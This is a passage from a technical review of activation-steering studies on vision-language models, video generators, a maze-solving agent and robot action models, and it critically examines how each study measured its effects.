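Small human checks would help with all of these scores. If a scorer detects the style in 95% of the pictures, but people who look at 100 of those see it in only 70, the real rate is probably nearer 67%, plus whatever the scorer missed. The people should see steered and unsteered pictures in random order, without knowing which is which, and answer separate questions about the concept and the rest of the picture.

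### Steering a video generator for quality

*Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (Cheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports human preference studies as well as automatic scores. The method aims to make videos look better and more coherent over time, and has no target concept.

A few activations in video generators are often more than 50 times larger than average. They are largest in the first frame and somewhat larger at the edges of later frames than in the middle. In a test on the generator Wan2.1 with 100 sets of matched videos, setting these activations to zero made the next block's updates at those positions 1.3 to 1.5 times as large, and enlarging them cut the updates to about half. The large activations seem to limit how much the network changes those parts of the video.

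The method strengthens this brake during the first few denoising steps by setting the activations at those positions to a multiple of the largest activation in the video, while keeping their signs. It uses the early steps because the measured difference between edges and middle is clearest then and fades as denoising continues.

The team tested four generators, with 4,700 videos per model and setting, on VBench, which combines seven scores for quality and nine for how well a video matches its prompt. Steering raised the combined score on all four. Setting the activations to zero tended to lower quality, and multiplying them by a fixed factor helped only a little, so not every change at those positions improves the video. The team also reports that the steered videos did better in the human preference studies.

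Preference is close to the right measure for this purpose, because the aim is a video that people like better. Preference would be much weaker evidence for SAeUron or Linear-AcT, because a viewer may prefer a steered picture of a kitchen for its colours and not notice that it still contains the dog that steering was supposed to remove.

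## Answers from steered vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and answers in words. Many of these answers are either right or wrong, such as the number of cups on a table. But the answers also depend on the language model's existing biases about what is usually on a table and which words to use. Steering can raise accuracy by changing those biases, even if the model gets no more information from the picture than before.

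### From picture to answer

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the usual design of a vision-language model in *Seeing or Knowing?*. An image encoder, typically CLIP or SigLIP, turns the picture into a list of vectors. A small network called the projector converts each one into an image token, which is a vector of the same size as those a pretrained language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image tokens and the question as one sequence and writes the answer.

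A tester can edit the encoder, the image tokens from the projector, or the layers of the language model. Editing the encoder or the projector's output leaves the language model unchanged, so a changed answer shows that the language model uses the edited visual information. Editing the language model's layers can change the image tokens, how the model interprets the question, or which answer it chooses, and a better score doesn't show which of these caused the improvement.

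Pach and colleagues steer LLaVA, an open vision-language model, by attaching a sparse autoencoder to its CLIP encoder and turning up one feature. In one demonstration, they gave LLaVA a white image and asked for a short love poem. Turning up a "pencil" feature moved the poem towards pencils, so a CLIP feature can affect what the language model writes. But a white image has no content to preserve, so the demonstration doesn't show whether the same edit would preserve the other content of a real photograph.

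### Swapping one colour for another

Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, edit the image tokens. They compute a direction for "red" by averaging the tokens that show red shapes in synthetic pictures and subtracting the average over all tokens. To turn red into blue, they replace every token h with

h − (r·h)r + (r·h)b,

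where r and b are the directions for red and blue. If a token has a component of 3 along r, the edit removes it and adds 3 along b. A token with no red in it stays the same, and there is no strength to tune.

The team tested this on 60 photographs, changing each object's colour to each of five others. A swap succeeded if the model named the new colour. In a harder test on synthetic pictures with several objects, they swapped combinations such as "red square" for "blue triangle". The model had to report the new object, stop reporting the old one, and still describe a third object correctly. The table gives success rates in percent for three models.

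| Source of the direction | Colour: Qwen | Colour: InternVL | Colour: Gemma | Colour and shape: Qwen | Colour and shape: InternVL | Colour and shape: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 3.7 | 61.1 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Classifier, simplified with principal components | 32.2 | 92.0 | 16.3 | 44.2 | 46.8 | 17.9 |
| Averages | 84.7 | 88.4 | 95.7 | 78.1 | 35.9 | 75.3 |

Averages steer much better than the plain classifier's directions, as they did with printed words in CLIP and SigLIP. The harder test also gives better evidence that the edit changes the representation of a particular object. An edit that only made the word "blue" more likely in any answer could pass the first test, but it would often fail the harder one by changing the description of the third object.

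The same study tries to explain why these models make mistakes in crowded pictures. It shows a model 2 to 40 coloured shapes and asks, for example, whether there is a purple heart. The models more often missed the heart, or reported one that wasn't there, when another shape's direction was close to the heart's. Accuracy correlated negatively with the highest similarity between the target's direction and that of any other shape in the picture, with coefficients between −0.90 and −0.97 when the target was present and between −0.69 and −0.88 when it was absent.

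These correlations look stronger than they are, because Savietto and colleagues grouped the pictures by similarity and averaged within each group, which hides the variation between individual pictures. A picture with 39 other shapes is also more likely to contain a very similar one than a picture with a single other shape, so the similarity partly measures crowding. Comparing pictures with equal numbers of shapes would separate the two effects. The steering experiments show that the directions affect answers, but not that overlap between them causes the search errors. One could test that by steering a purple star's tokens away from the "purple heart" direction and checking whether false reports become rarer.

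### Directions taken from text

Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found their steering directions without pictures. Many vision-language models are built from a text-only language model, and the team computed the directions in that text-only model. For spatial relations, they took sentences containing words such as "left" or "under" and subtracted the average activation of the other words from that of the spatial words. They also tried finding directions with a linear classifier and a sparse autoencoder. They then added the direction to the image tokens, the question's tokens or both, in one layer of the vision-language model.

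The steering layer and strength were chosen using training questions from CV-Bench, a set of questions about photographs, and then tested on five other datasets. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over three models.

| Dataset | Task | Prompting | Sparse autoencoder | Linear classifier | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What'sUp-A | Spatial relations | +0.2 | +7.5 | +6.3 | +6.3 |
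| What'sUp-B | Spatial relations | +0.8 | +1.0 | +0.8 | +3.8 |
| BLINK | Locating objects | +0.7 | +2.8 | +1.0 | +3.8 |
| CLEVR | Counting | +2.7 | +16.9 | +9.9 | +19.6 |
| Super-CLEVR | Counting | +0.9 | +1.9 | +1.5 | +4.3 |

The study's largest gains were 15.8 percentage points for spatial relations and 34.2 for counting, each from a single combination of model, method and dataset. The spatial gain, from 62.7% to 78.5%, was for the smallest model, PaliGemma2-3B, with the classifier's direction on What'sUp-A. The same model and method lost 3.1 points on What'sUp-B, which asks the same kind of question about objects closer in size. The counting gain, from 59.8% to 94.0%, was for Idefics3-8B with the difference in means on CLEVR. The same model and method gained 2.0 points on Super-CLEVR.

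Gan and colleagues point out that the CLEVR result is odd because the unsteered Idefics3 did better on Super-CLEVR (66.5%), which is supposed to be harder. All three kinds of direction raised its CLEVR accuracy by at least 24 points. The unsteered model may have made a systematic error on CLEVR, such as answering in the wrong form or giving one number too often, that almost any reasonable steering would correct. Comparing its wrong answers before and after steering would show whether this happened.

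On spatial questions from CV-Bench, editing the question's tokens helped more than editing the image tokens. With the difference in means, editing the question's tokens raised Idefics3's score by 6.7 points (ten of the 150 test questions), while editing the image tokens raised it by 3.3 points (five questions). In Idefics3, later tokens can't affect earlier ones, so if the picture comes before the question, as is usual, editing the question can't change the image tokens. The ten extra correct answers would then have to come from better use of the same visual information.

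The comparison with prompting slightly favours steering, because the team picked the best of 30 prompts but the best of 96 combinations of layer and steering strength, and used up to 50 questions from each new dataset to decide which tokens to edit. The main results don't include steering with a random direction tuned in the same way.

In *MAST* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026), LLaVA-1.5 averaged 50.9% on CV-Bench without steering and 52.3% with a random direction of matched length. Six existing steering methods, each with its strength tuned, all scored below the random direction, between 45.0% and 51.1%. Their directions came from right and wrong answers to questions about pictures, so this isn't a replication of the results with text-derived directions.

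The team's own method chooses a direction for each question by finding similar examples, and it scored 68.0%. But the gain disappeared when the team computed the directions from instructions instead of from right and wrong answers. CV-Bench's distance questions offer two objects to choose from, so guessing should score about 50%, yet the unsteered model scored 23% and the steered one 40%. Scores this far below chance usually come from a preference for certain answers or from answers in the wrong form. If that happened here, part of the improvement probably came from changes in answer preference or form rather than from better vision.

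### Objects that aren't there

Vision-language models sometimes mention objects that aren't in the picture, an error called object hallucination. POPE, the most common test for it, consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a fork in the image?" The correct answer is yes for half of the questions. The other half are about absent objects, chosen at random, because they are among the most common objects, or because they often appear alongside the objects in the picture. Questions of the last kind, called "adversarial", are the hardest.

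CHAIR scores captions by either the share of mentioned objects that aren't in the picture or the share of captions that mention at least one such object. If a caption mentions a dog, a ball, a frisbee and a bench, but the picture has no bench, its score on the first version is 25%. Lower is better, so a model that writes only "a dog" for every picture of a dog gets a perfect score. Interpreting CHAIR therefore also requires the share of real objects that the captions mention.

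POPE has a similar weakness. Suppose a model answers "yes" when its score for "yes" is higher than its score for "no". For a photograph of a kitchen, the "yes" score leads by 3 for a table, 0.6 for a half-hidden cup, and 0.4 for a fork that isn't there. Steering with a direction that lowers each lead by 1 changes them to 2, −0.4 and −0.6. The model stops reporting the absent fork but now misses the cup too.

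Such a direction might reduce false "yes" answers from 20 to 6 over 100 questions, and correct "yes" answers from 46 to 38. Accuracy would rise from 76% to 82%, although the edit used no information from the pictures, and the share of real objects found would fall from 92% to 76%. Someone who looked only at accuracy, or only at false "yes" answers, would conclude that steering had improved the model's vision.

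*SteerVLM* (Sivakumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows something similar. It reports accuracy and F1 on POPE-style questions for LLaVA-1.5 under several steering methods. If half of the correct answers are yes, these two scores are enough to calculate both kinds of error. The table gives the calculated errors for the adversarial questions, rounded to whole numbers.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | F1 (%) | False objects per 100 questions | Real objects missed per 100 questions |
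|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.8 | 81.7 | 15 | 5 |
| ML-ACT | 79.8 | 75.7 | 2 | 19 |
| CAA | 53.0 | 68.0 | 47 | 0 |
| SteerVLM | 81.5 | 82.5 | 12 | 6 |

ML-ACT, which Rodríguez and colleagues used to add styles to pictures, did not change the model's accuracy. The model almost never reported objects that weren't there, but it missed more than a third of the real ones. CAA, which adds a difference in means, made the model answer "yes" to nearly everything. The steering strength was probably too high, because Chen and colleagues tuned it and got 77.0% on adversarial POPE questions with the same model.

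SteerVLM is more accurate than the unsteered model, but it also answers "yes" less often, so part of its gain could come from the same kind of shift. A simple control would be to subtract a constant from the unsteered model's "yes" score until it answers "yes" as often as the steered model. If its accuracy also rose to 81.5%, a change of threshold would be enough to produce the whole gain.

Whether a push towards "no" helps depends on how often the model answers "yes" without steering. In *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding* (2024), an older LLaVA model answered "yes" to about 84% of POPE questions, so almost any push towards "no" would have helped. In one POPE setting from *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), unsteered LLaVA-1.5 had a precision of 88.0% and a recall of 72.8%, which implies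 that it answered "yes" to only about 41% of the questions. In that setting, a push towards "yes" might raise accuracy.

*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) shows this dependence with methods that adjust the output probabilities instead of steering activations. One of them, VCD, raised the share of "yes" answers on one set of questions from 39% to 46%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another set, VCD raised the share from 54% to 63%, but accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. Readers can check for this effect in a steering study if it reports the share of "yes" answers, or precision and recall.

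Yes-or-no answers may not predict what a model writes in a caption. *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), a study of training methods, therefore measures hallucination in both. A steering direction that suppresses the word "yes" could do well on POPE's yes-or-no questions but leave captions unchanged, because captions rarely contain that word.

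### Captions with an intended mood

SteerVLM is a trained network with 0.14% as many parameters as the model it steers. A user supplies two prompts, such as "Volunteering feels fulfilling" and "Volunteering feels like an obligation". At each layer of the language model, the network uses the activations for both prompts to compute a change for each token. It has no fixed concept direction, so its results don't show whether a single direction would be enough to steer the model.

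To train and test it, Sivakumar and colleagues built VNIA (Visual Narrative Intent Alignment), which has 61,391 web images and 463 prompts. GPT-4o generated pairs of opposing prompts, which the team edited by hand. They used CLIP to match prompts with images that were related, but not too obviously. The large vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-72B then wrote captions and short stories that conveyed the intended belief without stating it.

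The main comparison uses five pairs of prompts with 20 images each. A judge model marks each answer as pass or fail on ten criteria, and the score is the share passed. SteerVLM scored 0.71, and CAA, the next best method, scored 0.57. The paper identifies the judge as an OpenAI model in one place and as Qwen2.5-VL-72B in another. If it was Qwen, the same model also wrote the answers that SteerVLM learned from, which is a problem AxBench has too.

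The criteria are a bigger problem. Only four of the ten measure whether the intended belief is present, central, detectable and reflected in the mood. The other six measure whether an answer is clear, cautious and based on the image, and whether it avoids mentioning the opposite belief or repeating the prompt. A careful, ordinary caption could pass all six and score 0.6, more than any method except SteerVLM. The comparison doesn't include the unsteered model, so we can't tell whether the other methods had any useful effect. Reporting the four belief criteria separately would solve this.

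Blind human ratings using the same criteria support SteerVLM's lead. On two randomly chosen prompt pairs, people gave it an average of 7.1 out of 10, compared with 6.2 for CAA. On one of those pairs, SteerVLM led by only 6.2 to 6.0. Neither pair was among the two for which the judge had given SteerVLM its largest leads.

People rated failed steering much more harshly than the judge did. They gave ML-ACT 1.7 out of 10, while the judge gave it 0.46 out of 1 on the same two pairs. The team found that ML-ACT sometimes produced broken answers. A broken or nearly empty answer can still avoid expressing the opposite belief, inventing facts or repeating the prompt, which may be why the judge gave ML-ACT almost half marks.

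VNIA is about the closest this field has come to a dedicated steering benchmark. The steering benchmarks that Yang and colleagues describe in their 2026 review are for language models. Studies of vision-language models mostly reuse tests such as POPE and CV-Bench, which weren't designed for steering, or build their own. *TRAPSBench* (2026), for example, is a benchmark of video questions, some of which have no valid answer, and includes a steering experiment on Qwen3-VL-8B. Three models judge the responses, one of them from the same family as the steered model. A steering direction computed with one prompt also controlled behaviour under a different prompt, which is evidence that it doesn't depend on one particular wording.

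### Telling perception from language habits

If steering improves a model's answers about pictures, the simplest way to check whether the improvement depends on the pictures is to swap them. Suppose steering raises accuracy from 60% to 70%. The tester then pairs each question with another question's picture but keeps the original answer key. If steering now raises accuracy from 40% to 50%, the whole gain is probably due to better guessing from the wording of the questions. If accuracy stays at 40% with steering, the gain depends on having the right picture. Neither Gan and colleagues nor Sivakumar and colleagues include this check in their main results.

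Blank images show a model's habits more directly. If an unsteered model answers "yes" to 40% of POPE questions about a blank image and a steered one to 10%, the drop has two possible explanations. The steered model may have a stronger bias toward "no", or it may rely more on the picture, which is empty. Asking about objects that are present in ordinary photographs would help distinguish the two explanations, since a bias toward "no" would make the model miss more of those objects.

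A tester can also compare a steered model's gains on questions that need the picture with its gains on questions that don't. HallusionBench, which *When Images Speak Louder* (2025) uses to test another way of reducing hallucination, divides its 1,129 yes-or-no questions this way. Equal gains on both kinds would suggest that steering changed the model's answering habits or general reasoning, while a gain only on questions that need the picture would suggest that the model uses visual information better.

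The most informative questions are those for which the picture and common knowledge give different answers. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) introduced Visual CounterFact, a dataset of pictures showing objects in the wrong colours or sizes. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses 469 of these pictures. For a blue strawberry, it asks the model both what colour the strawberry is and what colour strawberries usually are. It analyses only the pictures for which the unmodified model answers both questions correctly. This suits a study of how a model resolves the conflict, but a steering test limited to those pictures would leave out the failures that steering is meant to fix.

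WhatIfVis, the benchmark from *Seeing or Knowing?*, has 3,049 examples about colour, count, size, weight, and time or place. In one, the image shows the Eiffel Tower in a desert, and the question is what surrounds it. The prompt instructs the model either to consider only the image (the answer is "desert") or to ignore it ("cityscape"). The main score, *pair accuracy*, is the share of examples for which the model prefers the correct one of the two answers under both instructions. A model that always follows the image or always follows common knowledge scores 0.

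Without steering, six models followed the image in 45.7% of cases when instructed to and ignored it in 68.9% when instructed to, but their pair accuracy, the share of examples where they got both right, was only 14.7%. This is almost the lowest value possible (45.7 + 68.9 − 100 = 14.6%), so the models almost never got both wrong. They got exactly one right on about 85% of examples. Because there were only two possible answers, they preferred the same answer under both instructions on those examples.

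Li and colleagues also steered the models. They fine-tuned a copy of each model to follow the instructions "use the image" and "use common knowledge", and used the copy to find a direction u for relying on the image. They then removed the instruction from the prompt and edited the original model's hidden state h, setting its component along u to one constant for "use the image" and another for "use common knowledge". For example, if h = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), constants of 5 and −5 would give (5, 4) and (−5, 4).

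| Intervention | Pair accuracy on pictures (%) |
|---|---|
| Instructions only | 14.7 |
| Steering along u, without instructions | 37.7 |
| Steering along a random direction | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning, with instructions | 52.7 |

The team concludes from the random direction's low score of 5.9 that it disrupts the model. However, if this control also ran without instructions, its score should be compared with 0 rather than 14.7, because an edit with no effect would give the same answer both times and score 0. The 5.9 then suggests that the random direction had a small effect and occasionally switched the answer the right way. The learned direction still does far better, and a preference for one word is unlikely to explain its advantage, because each example requires two different answers to the same question and picture.

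This kind of steering changes how a model uses visual information it has already extracted, because the edit applies to the last token before the answer, after the model has processed the image tokens. A separate experiment suggests that the model has often extracted the information it needs. The team trained an image generator, only on normal photographs, to redraw pictures from the image tokens in the language model's last layer. They then gave three models pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs. The models almost never counted the legs correctly, but 93% to 98% of the redrawn animals had the same wrong number of legs as the originals.

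WhatIfVis also presents each false fact as a sentence, such as one stating that the Eiffel Tower stands in a desert. When instructed to, unsteered models followed the sentence 73.9% of the time and the picture 45.7% of the time. They were about equally good at ignoring each (69.5% and 68.9%). The models therefore struggle mainly to use what a picture shows when it contradicts common knowledge. Steering raised their success at ignoring pictures to 77.6%. Together with the pair accuracy of 37.7%, this implies that steered models followed the picture in at most about 60% of cases, still less often than unsteered models followed a sentence.

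## Predictions and actions of steered video models and agents

A tester can observe whether a steered robot moves more slowly, or which corridor a steered maze agent takes, without using another model as a judge. A video encoder takes no actions, so the tester has to measure some other outcome. If that measurement comes from the edited representation, the edit itself can guarantee that the test succeeds.

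### A physics direction in VideoMAE

VideoMAE is a 12-layer encoder trained to reconstruct hidden parts of videos. In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) tried to steer its "judgment" of whether a scene is physically possible. Alam used 180 possible and 180 impossible videos from IntPhys, a set of computer-rendered scenes with matched possible and impossible versions, and held out 72 of the 360 for testing. In the impossible versions, an object may jump to another place or pass through a solid object.

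For each layer, Alam averaged a video's tokens into one vector and trained a logistic regression to predict from it whether the video was labeled "impossible". Layer 5 gave the highest accuracy, 70.1%, where guessing would give 50%. The steering direction v is the layer 5 classifier's weight vector, scaled to length 1. Steering adds αv to every token at layer 5, with α ranging from −20 to 20 in steps of 5.

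The *flip rate* is the share of test videos whose predicted label changes. *Directional purity* is the cosine similarity between v and the actual change in f, so it is 1 if the representation moved exactly along v.

Steering with α = 5 raised the average probability of "impossible" from 0.595 to 1.000, and α = −5 lowered it to about 0. The flip rates were 0.25 and 0.75, respectively, because the classifier labelled about three-quarters of the videos impossible before steering. Stronger steering had no additional effect. Since 5 was the smallest strength tested, the effect may saturate well below it.

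The classifier that produced v also scores the result, which makes these flips inevitable. Adding αv to every token adds αv to their average, so the classifier's score becomes

w·(f + αv) + b = w·f + b + α‖w‖.

If w has length 2 and a video starts with a score of −1, steering with α = 5 raises the score to 9 and the probability of "impossible" from 27% to 99.99%. The algebra holds for any input, so the same would happen with a video of pure static, and using held-out videos doesn't help. Purity at layer 5 is 1.00 for the same reason.

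A flip therefore shows only that the edit pushed f across the boundary used to define the edit, not that VideoMAE uses this direction for anything. The encoder itself doesn't label scenes possible or impossible. With steering at α = 5, the classifier labels all 72 test videos impossible. Half of them are possible, so its accuracy is 50%, no better than chance.

Alam also added the layer-5 direction at each of the other layers, numbered 0 to 11, with α = 10. The flip rate was 0.25 for layers 0 to 5 and zero for layers 6 to 11. The classifier always reads layer 5, which edits at later layers can't change, so the zeros don't support Alam's conclusion that the effect is localised. The results for layers 0 to 4 are more informative. Purity rises from 0.38 at layer 0 to 0.72 at layer 4, so part of the added vector reaches layer 5. Adding a random vector at the same layers would show whether flips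 require this particular direction, but the study only measures the angle between v and one random vector.

Alam computes a direction for each of the three physical principles in IntPhys, finds that they are 76° to 86° apart, and concludes that VideoMAE represents the principles separately. However, each direction comes from only about a third of the videos, and noise alone increases the angle between estimated directions. A baseline would be the angle between two directions for the same principle, computed from different halves of its videos. If that angle were also 76°, the angles between principles would be little evidence that VideoMAE represents them separately.

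A convincing test would measure the outcome without a classifier. Alam suggests connecting the steered encoder to VideoMAE's decoder, which fills in the hidden patches. If steering towards "impossible" made a ball vanish from the reconstructed frames, researchers could see the change directly.

### A ball that rolls the other way

In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) did look at the resulting video. They steered three video generators, Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0, to change the direction in which a ball rolls. They used simulated videos of rolling balls to train a linear model to predict the direction of motion, then used its weights as steering vectors, one for each token. During the early, noisiest denoising steps, they rotated each token's activation part of the way towards its vector.

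They always pushed towards the right and used only random seeds for which the unsteered ball rolls left, so any ball that then rolls right has changed direction because of the edit. As a control, they pushed towards the left with the same method, which flipped no balls. Stating in the prompt that the ball rolls right flipped 30% of balls with Wan, 1.7% with CogVideoX and 4% with Open-Sora. The rightward push flipped more balls than the prompt did on all three models.

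The edited activations have to pass through the rest of the network and many more denoising steps before a ball appears, so these flips are not automatic. The leftward control shows that the method doesn't make balls roll right regardless of the vector. A random vector of the same strength would be a useful second control.

Kneifl and colleagues also tried the kind of edit that Alam used, which computes a single vector from averaged tokens and adds it to all of them. Linear models trained on averaged activations accurately predicted quantities such as speed and gravity, but adding their directions to every token did not steer the model successfully. VideoMAE is an encoder, so the failure may not carry over to generators. Still, it shows that this kind of edit can score perfectly on a classifier of averaged activations and fail in the video.

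Averaging activations over tokens seems to lose information in robot models too. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) cites a study of five such models in which averaging destroyed information needed for choosing actions.

### The maze agent and its cheese vector

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes an early steering experiment on an agent, a network that takes an image of a maze as input and outputs a move. Other researchers had trained it in mazes where a piece of cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to the corner anyway. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

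To get a "cheese vector", the team ran the network on a counterfactual pair of mazes, identical except that only one contained the cheese, with the agent at its starting position in both. At a layer about halfway through the network, they subtracted the activations without the cheese from those with it, which gives a vector of 32,768 numbers.

They then subtracted the vector while the agent moved through the maze. In 100 mazes, they measured the probability that the agent would move towards the cheese at the *decision square*, where the path to the cheese separates from the path to the corner. Subtracting the vector lowered this probability substantially.

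Adding the cheese vector had no effect. Because the addition is exactly as large as the subtraction, the size of the edit alone can't explain why subtracting the vector changed the agent's route. A second vector, meant to attract the agent to the top-right corner, worked when added but not when subtracted.

The team's other controls replaced activations with those from other mazes. Eleven groups of activations, called channels, had seemed to track the cheese. Replacing these with activations from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the move changed in 11%, so the channels mostly but not only reflect the cheese's location. In another comparison over 30 mazes, replacing the 11 channels with those from random mazes changed the action probabilities by 1.26% on average,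 compared with 0.54% for 11 randomly chosen channels. Because these controls test the channels, a random vector as long as the cheese vector would be a more direct comparison for the subtraction experiment.

Mini and colleagues could also redirect the agent by raising a single activation in one channel, at the point corresponding to the target square. They scored this by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves on the direct path, which averaged 0.647 over the squares of 13 × 13 mazes. This score is a per-move average, not the chance of reaching the target. On a ten-move path, a score of 0.647 means the agent follows the whole path without a detour only 1.3% of the time (0.647¹⁰ ≈ 0.013). Editing all 11 channels raised the average to 0.695, and moving the real cheese worked better still.

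The team describes the edits as acting on the agent's goals, but its route doesn't show whether the agent has stopped pursuing cheese or stopped detecting it. Their evidence suggests that the edits affect detection. Subtracting the vector often had the same effect as deleting the cheese from the picture. A vector from one maze also worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, whereas a vector for the goal of finding cheese should work wherever the cheese is.

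### Slow and low movements on a robot arm

A vision-language-action model receives camera images and an instruction such as "place penguin in basket", and controls a robot by outputting tokens that encode movements. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) steered two of these models by setting a few neurons to a fixed value. They chose the neurons by the words each one makes more likely, such as "slow" and "safe", so they didn't need example movements to find a steering direction.

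They first tested OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model, on ten simulated tasks from the LIBERO-Long benchmark, with ten runs per task for each setting. Activating "fast" neurons made the arm's end move 27.73% further on average than activating "slow" ones. Because both models were steered, this comparison doesn't show whether the "fast" neurons sped the arm up or the "slow" ones slowed it down.

The tests on a physical UR5 arm included the missing baselines. The team fine-tuned a second model, π0-FAST, on demonstrations at different heights and speeds, with instructions that didn't mention height or speed. They then compared steering against no intervention, extra words in the prompt and six randomly chosen neurons, with ten runs each. The arm stayed lowest with the "low" neurons and made the smallest movements with the "slow" neurons. The "high", "fast" and random neurons made little difference.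 Adding words to the prompt had a weaker effect than steering.

In the speed test, the team computed the movement that each version of the model would make at every step, but the arm carried out only the unsteered one. The comparison is clean because every version received the same camera images, but the test doesn't show how the steered model would continue from a new position after a slow movement. In the height test, the arm carried out the steered movements.

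Häon and colleagues report no success rates, so it is unclear whether the low-moving arm still got the penguin into the basket. They acknowledge that a cluster of neurons may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck". Ten runs per setting would also be too few to detect anything but a large drop in the success rate. For example, a fall from eight successes in ten to three in ten would give a p-value of 0.07 on Fisher's exact test.

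### Speed and task success together

Observing a model's movements shows whether an edit affects what the model finally does, which a score on a representation does not establish. The difference matters in robot models. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) found that the information needed to connect an instruction to the scene was over 99% decodable from the activations, and located the problem later, in the part of the model that produces actions. But a slower robot may have been steered or merely impaired. If it takes 15 seconds instead of 10 and still completes eight tasks out of ten, it can fairly be described as slower. If it completes only two, it may be slow because it keeps dropping the cup. The tester should also extend the time limit so that a robot that moves slowly but correctly does not fail just because it runs out of time.

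In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) tried to make OpenVLA move faster in four groups of simulated LIBERO tasks, and measured both speed and success. They tested fixed steering strengths and two controllers that adjust the strength during the task. One controller compares the current speed with a target of 30 cm/s. The other, trained separately for each task, learns from rewards for speed and task completion. The table gives averages over the four groups, calculated from the published results. "Speed above threshold" measures how far the speed exceeds 20 cm/s and ignores slower moments.

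| Steering | Average speed (cm/s) | Speed above threshold (cm/s) | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.24 | 3.01 | 71.4 |
| Fixed, strength 5 | 14.40 | 3.03 | 71.6 |
| Fixed, strength 10 | 14.14 | 3.00 | 57.9 |
| Fixed, strength 20 | 12.31 | 4.19 | 1.9 |
| Controller with speed target | 14.26 | 3.00 | 72.5 |
| Controller trained with rewards | 14.21 | 2.95 | 76.1 |

Strength 20 succeeded only on speed above the threshold. Average speed fell by 28% in one group of tasks and by 32% in another, and almost no runs completed the task. The arm probably made occasional fast movements but achieved little in between.

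The controllers preserve or improve task success, and the team concludes that they also maintain the desired steering, but the robot is no faster than before by either speed measure. The reward-trained controller's gain of about 5 points shows that adjusting these neurons can help with the tasks it trained on, but not that it can control speed.

On another set of simulated tasks, from BridgeData V2, that controller achieved both aims, raising average speed from 16.93 to 21.38 and the success rate from 40% to 48.9%. A fixed strength of 20 increased speed further, to 25.18, but success fell to 14.9%. Both scores are needed to see that the controller made the robot faster without impairing it, while the fixed strength also impaired it.

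The same issue arises with height. When the team steered another model, X-VLA, to lift its arm higher with a fixed strength of 20, the arm's height above a threshold, summed over the whole run, rose from 162 to 627. Yet its average height fell slightly, and success dropped from 59% to 25%. Failed runs probably lasted longer, which gave the total more time to grow. For example, an arm that stays 5 cm above the threshold for 900 steps gets a higher total than one that stays 10 cm above it for 100.

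If the aim of steering is to complete the task, success is the only outcome that needs measuring. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) steers robot models towards the internal states of successful runs and reports an average improvement of 40% on three tasks with a physical robot. Impairing the model couldn't by itself produce this improvement, but the result doesn't show which aspect of the behaviour changed.

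When a model rarely succeeds, its successes may be accidental. *DeRail* (2026) disrupted the visual input of several robot models, and success fell to zero for nearly all combinations of model and task group. Two models still completed 6.8% and 7.4% of the tasks in one group, largely by accident. The few successful runs at strength 20 in the speed test, between 1% and 2.5% in each group, may also have been accidental.
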